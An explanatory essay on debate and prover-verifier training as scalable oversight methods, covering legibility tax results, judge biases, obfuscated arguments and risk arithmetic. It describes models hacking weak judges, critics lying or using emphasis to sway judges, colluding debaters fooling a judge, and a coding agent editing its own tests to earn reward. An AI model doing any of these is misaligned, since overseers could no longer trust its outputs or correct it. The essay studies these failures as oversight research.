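Making answers easier to check can make them less accurate, even without an opponent. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model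 outputs* (2024), these checkers made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimized solutions.

The researchers then trained the model to convince a checker that had been trained with about a thousandth as much computing power. In some attempts the model had to convince the checker of a correct solution, and in others of a wrong one. The wrong solutions that fooled the checker became part of its next round of training, so that the same tricks would stop working. Debate training also rewards a model for convincing a weaker one, but in this experiment no opponent pointed out errors, and the checker learned from an answer key.

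After several rounds of this training, the model solved more problems than it had at the start, and people could check its honest solutions as well as they could before the training. But its accuracy rose only half as much as it did when the researchers rewarded right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60 percent with this training and about 80 percent with rewards for right answers alone. This difference is called the *legibility tax*.

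When the checker was ten thousand times smaller than the model, training became unstable and the solutions were inaccurate and hard to follow. When the two were the same size, the model became accurate but its solutions were still hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better training settings might change both results.

They also suspected that their method exaggerated the tax, because the model had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models.

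| Model | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only to solve problems | 57.0% |
| The same solver, with a separate model rewriting its solutions | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and convince the checker | 22.3% |

The rewritten solutions kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the loss comes from one design and is not an unavoidable result of making solutions legible. It is weaker evidence that the rewritten solutions are easy for people to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. The model in the last row had no private space to reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of its poor result. A rewritten solution need not reflect how the solver reached its answer, so a reader can use it to check the answer but not to learn what the solver was doing.

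The DeepMind debaters already had a partial version of this separation, since they reasoned privately before writing for the judge. Kenton and colleagues also made a proposer that had no critic write its solution in short numbered steps. With this format, its accuracy peaked lower and it then hacked the judge more severely. The format did not help this judge, although it looks easy to check, and following it may have taken some of the model's effort away from the mathematics.

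In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) train a stronger model to write readable solutions by having a weaker one take over at random points. The stronger model earns a reward only if they reach the right answer together, so it has to write in a way that the weaker one can continue. In one test, the share of its answers that used a specialized notation fell from 99 percent to zero within 20 training updates. It remained more accurate than the weaker model, but it could still have lost some of its original accuracy.

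The apparent size of the tax also depends on how researchers define legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that they have used the word to mean several things, including whether a weak checker can catch bad answers and whether a person can follow the reasoning.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* also notes that reasoning can make sense from line to line yet skip a crucial step that only a stronger model could fill in. A person with 45 seconds to check a solution could easily miss the gap, but a weaker model that had to continue from that point would probably get stuck.

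## Whether better design can remove the conflicts

No debate protocol yet meets every requirement, and researchers disagree about whether further work will produce one. At the alignment conference ILIAD III in August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate paper, argued about the prospects with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed Irving's new research organization, Resolution, and went on to discuss scalable oversight in depth.

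Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as techniques. A good protocol might exist without any company finding it in time, paying for it or applying it properly under competition. Proofs about debate are relevant only to whether such a protocol exists. Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but that doesn't mean he is confident in debate. Resolution is pursuing several theoretical and experimental approaches, any of which could fail, in the hope that at least one will give people good reason to trust a superintelligence before they train it.

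### Persuading a judge and beating an opponent

A common argument against debate is that as debaters become more capable, they get better at convincing people of false claims as well as true ones. The truth may always be easier to defend when the claim is simple. But when it is complex, such as whether a particular AI system is safe to run, a capable enough debater could make a convincing case for either answer. The verdict would then depend on something other than the truth, and complex questions are the ones people need help with.

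The premise about skill is plausible, since AI systems already out-persuade human experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters (Techdirt, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, 2026).

A debater that persuades a judge of either answer when nobody replies is acting as a consultant. Suppose it succeeds 95 percent of the time, whichever answer it defends. The truth could still win nearly all, half or almost none of the debates between two such debaters, because the figure only measures persuasion without an opponent. When the debaters are equally skilled, their skill cancels out and the verdict depends on whatever other advantage one side has.

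The argument therefore also needs the premise that the remaining advantage favors the truth. Competition alone doesn't ensure this. A competitive market in vitamin pills makes the pills cheap, but it doesn't make buyers healthier if they overestimate what the pills do. Similarly, two excellent debaters will each find the argument that works best on the judge, and if the judge has a bias, one of those arguments may exploit it.

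A toy model shows how the advantage could change with skill. Suppose an honest debater has a decisive rebuttal available and has a 1 percent chance of finding it each time it drafts an argument. Its opponent has a 0.1 percent chance per draft of finding a trick that fools the judge even after the rebuttal. If the opponent finds the trick, it wins. Otherwise the rebuttal wins, and if neither debater finds anything, the judge guesses. After *n* drafts each, the honest debater wins with probability

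0.999^*n* × (1 − 0.99^*n* / 2).

| Drafts per debater | Honest side wins | Honest side wins if no such trick exists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 55% |
| 100 | 74% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | Nearly 100% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why current experiments can't settle the question. In both columns, verdicts become more accurate as the number of drafts goes from 10 to 100, just as they did when Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive debaters. The columns diverge only when the debaters search hard enough to find rare tricks.

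An equal opponent helps most if pointing out a trick stops it from working, because such a trick doesn't belong in the first column. It is unclear how often pointing it out is enough. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, recognizing a targeted style did not make judges better at finding the culprit.

The worry is also serious even if debate fails on only some questions. A proposer that chooses its own answers would learn to tell the truth when the truth has the stronger case and to lie otherwise. If a falsehood has the stronger case on 3 percent of questions, a fully trained proposer would answer all of those questions wrongly, and more training would not help.

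Avoiding complex claims might remove the conflicts. If debaters propose a safety plan that the judge can't follow, the judge can reject it and ask for a simpler one, repeating this until a plan rests on principles that people understand. This could work if a simple and adequate plan exists, but if only complicated plans are adequate, the judge will end up choosing among simple plans that are inadequate.

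### When the lie is simpler than the truth

The 2022 blog post *The limits of AI safety via debate* lists objections and the answers that changed its author's mind. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the first version in the comments. The author then added the corrections and left the original claims in place.

The post's main example is a time traveller who claims to have played the video game Fortnite that day and has to convince a judge in 1800. An equally knowledgeable opponent denies it. The author first thought the judge would have to understand electricity, computers and the internet. Shah replied that the judge only has to find the claim about electricity more plausible than the opponent's denial. The opponent also has to choose which part of the story to attack, so the debate follows one path through the explanation and the judge doesn't need to understand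 all of it.

Shah's reply is persuasive about the amount of material, but a sensible person in 1800 would still find the denial more plausible at first. The traveller would do better with a demonstration. Alessandro Volta announced the first battery in 1800, and the traveller could build one from metal discs and salt water. That would establish a small part of the story, and the rest would need other demonstrations, some far beyond what workshops of the time could build.

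The author also suspected that some ideas, perhaps including string theory, are too hard for people however well somebody breaks them down. Shah answered that a judge above a certain threshold of ability can in principle follow anything through debate if a full explanation exists, even an exponentially large one. The author accepted this and kept only a practical worry about problems that would take many generations to explain. But obfuscated arguments show that debaters may be unable to find their way through an explanation even when one exists.

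Another objection was that some false ideas fit into a sentence but take a long explanation to rebut. One of the post's examples is the belief that tariffs benefit a country's economy, which takes some economics to rebut. A long explanation also gives a dishonest opponent more to quibble with. Shah replied that the honest debater can answer a bad simple argument by pointing out one thing it gets wrong, without first teaching the judge economics.

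The two disagreed longest about a case in which accepted physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The honest debater must introduce an unfamiliar theory, while the dishonest one can argue from what the judge already believes. The author pointed out that a judge who stops early will reward the dishonest side. Shah eventually persuaded the author that the honest debater could first expose flaws in the accepted theory and then introduce the alternative once the judge had seen that something was wrong.

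Exposing flaws works best when the judge can test the defender's answers, which may take longer than a debate. By 1859, for example, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. A critic of Newton could have pointed to this flaw, but a defender could have answered that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Mercury. This was a good answer, because astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by the same reasoning. A fair judge would probably have sided with Newton and been wrong, since Einstein explained the shift in 1915 without a new planet. A debater who knew Einstein's theory could have predicted how far the sun bends starlight, but the judge would have had to wait for an eclipse to check.

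Shah and the author agreed that debate depends on the 2018 paper's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They differed slightly on how rational even the best judges are. The author had worried that judges might be impatient, hide their confusion from colleagues or reject an answer because it was socially unacceptable. The author's example was the theory that Covid came from a laboratory, which many groups would have rejected in 2020. Shah replied that in AI safety the judges would be people who care about alignment and have clear incentives to get it right. His reply addresses laziness and bad faith better than bias, because people who care about alignment also want their safety methods to work, and Irving has warned about this kind of optimism.

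### Letting the last generation judge the next

Google DeepMind's case for continuing with debate mostly removes people as judges. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to train the next generation of AI systems with rewards from current ones. They see no practical alternative for long tasks, because a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens. A person reading at ordinary speed would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens of English. Instead of judging, people would write the rules of the debate, audit some of the results and revise the protocol.

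The purpose is to prevent one kind of misalignment, a general disposition to pursue ends by any means. Suppose a coding agent discovers that it can edit the tests it is supposed to pass, and the judge rewards it for passing. If training rewards enough tricks like this, the agent may acquire that disposition. A critic that exposes the edited tests would stop the reward and so might stop the disposition from forming. Kenton and colleagues consider this use of critics more important than holding debates on special datasets about honesty or deception.

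They also suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent that source is. If they are right, using a better judge only postpones the problem, and something has to adapt as the model does. In their scheme, that is the critic, which they compare to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts are. The critic may even lie, since developers keep only the proposer's answers.

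In practice the critic did not behave as a good attorney would. It often wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior "does not necessarily inspire confidence", and hope that other protocols or clearer rules in the judge's instructions will reduce it. The critic also has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before replying, whereas the proposer has to write something that will hold up against any reply.

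When a model from the previous generation serves as judge, its biases may pass to the next generation even if the proposer faces a critic. If the judge mistakes heavily commented code for maintainable code, for example, the proposer learns to add comments. The critic learns to attack something else, because objecting to the comments doesn't change the judge's decision. If the resulting model becomes the next judge, it may have the same preference, and the debate will not have exposed it. Human audits could catch this bias because it is easy to see, but they would have more trouble with one that the auditors share.

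Evaluation also gets harder on fuzzy tasks, which have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller debaters with a smaller judge, then using a more powerful model that took no part in the training to estimate whether the answers really improved. This is a reasonable way to study debate, but a developer training its most capable model has no stronger model to use, so it would have to assume that results from smaller models still apply.

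The scheme has to begin before models become seriously misaligned. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and two models that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge. In training, a debater that lets its opponent win gives up reward, which discourages collusion from starting but would probably not end collusion that was already established. Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend training models on debate first, then holding occasional debates during use to catch bad behavior.

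### Repairs that converge and repairs that don't

Supporters of debate think each failure of a protocol, from obfuscated arguments to overlong critiques, has led to a better design. Critics think each repair fixes only the failure someone happened to notice and not its cause, so a more capable debater will find another.

The theoretical work fits the supporters' account fairly well. Two quite different protocols now cover the same class of stable arguments, and a lower bound proved by Li and colleagues explains why black-box protocols can't extend much further with reasonable resources. If each repair only replaced one problem with another, researchers would be unlikely to reach the same limit twice and then prove that it exists.

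Nobody has a complete list of the ways a judge can go wrong, so it is unclear how many of them a practical repair has covered. For example, after a word limit kept DeepMind's critic from winning by length, its arguments relied on emphasis and quibbling instead. Experiments can also miss a failure because their questions are too easy to produce it, and a protocol hasn't been shown to handle well-constructed obfuscated arguments until it has been tested on them.

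Buhl and colleagues argue that debate would solve outer alignment if developers also had a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input and exploration guarantees. Outer alignment means that the training reward favors the behavior people want, and an exploration guarantee would ensure that training tries enough different behaviors to find the best one. These requirements differ greatly in scope. Researchers can study obfuscated arguments mathematically. But the requirement for good human input covers every systematic error that a debater might exploit, and a theorem about protocols can only assume those errors away or limit their number.

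Outer alignment is also only part of the problem. A model could receive the right rewards throughout training and still acquire aims that lead it to behave differently once it has opportunities that training never offered.

### Debate as a temporary measure

Some supporters of debate think it only has to help people supervise systems somewhat more capable than themselves, until AI systems become better than people at alignment research and can take over the judging. On this view, debate would never have to work with superintelligent debaters and a human judge.

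Paul Christiano, another author of the 2018 proposal, has a related hope. According to Patel's (2026) summary of his views in *Paul Christiano*, fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving their successors. Christiano also told Patel that superintelligence had perhaps a one in three chance of arriving within a year if development didn't slow down. A few generations of models could then pass very quickly, leaving little time to check the systems that are meant to take over this work.

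The plan is weakest at the point where developers hand judging over to AI systems. They would first need evidence that those systems are trustworthy, and much of it would come from debates with weaker judges. A persistent error in those debates could carry over into every later debate. Handing over to untrustworthy systems may also be harder to correct than an ordinary research mistake, because those same systems may be responsible for the correction.

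Critics also object that a partial solution can make developers less careful. If debate removes the visible failures, companies may train more capable systems sooner, and governments may see less reason to intervene. Defenders reply that this objection would apply to nearly all safety work. Engineers added seat belts to cars without calculating how much faster people would drive, and the belts still saved lives. Critics answer that AI differs from cars because companies can build systems they don't understand, each generation can do new kinds of things, and one failure could be permanent.

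Whether debate raises or lowers the total risk depends on how much safer it makes each step and how many more steps developers take because of it. Suppose they would take three risky steps without debate, each with a 10 percent chance of disaster, for a total risk of 27 percent. If debate halves the risk of each step, they would have to take seven steps before they were worse off, and it would be surprising if one safety method made them that much bolder. But if they believe debate has halved the risk when it has only cut it from 10 to 9 percent, a single extra step raises the total to 31 percent. Debate used as a temporary measure is therefore most dangerous when people overestimate how well it works, and a method that makes errors harder to see could lead them to overestimate it.

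### How reliable debate has to be

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The safety case of Buhl and colleagues allows for occasional errors because it covers low-stakes work that developers can correct. If an AI agent makes a million decisions and debate training keeps its error rate to one in 10,000, it will make about 100 errors. Developers can tolerate that if each error spoils an experiment. But if any error could cause a permanent loss of control, keeping the total risk below 1 percent would require an error rate of about one in 100 million. A guarantee that most answers on the training distribution are right is far too weak for this, and no experiment on debate has been large enough to measure such a rate.

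Results that are encouraging for supervising next year's research agents will therefore do little to reassure someone who expects superintelligence to present many chances for irreversible failure.

Combining methods can raise the chance that at least one works. If three approaches each had a 40 percent chance of working and their failures were independent, that chance would be 78 percent. This is the appeal of a portfolio like Resolution's. But approaches that depend on the same human judgments could fail together, and developers would still have to recognize which one had worked before relying on it.
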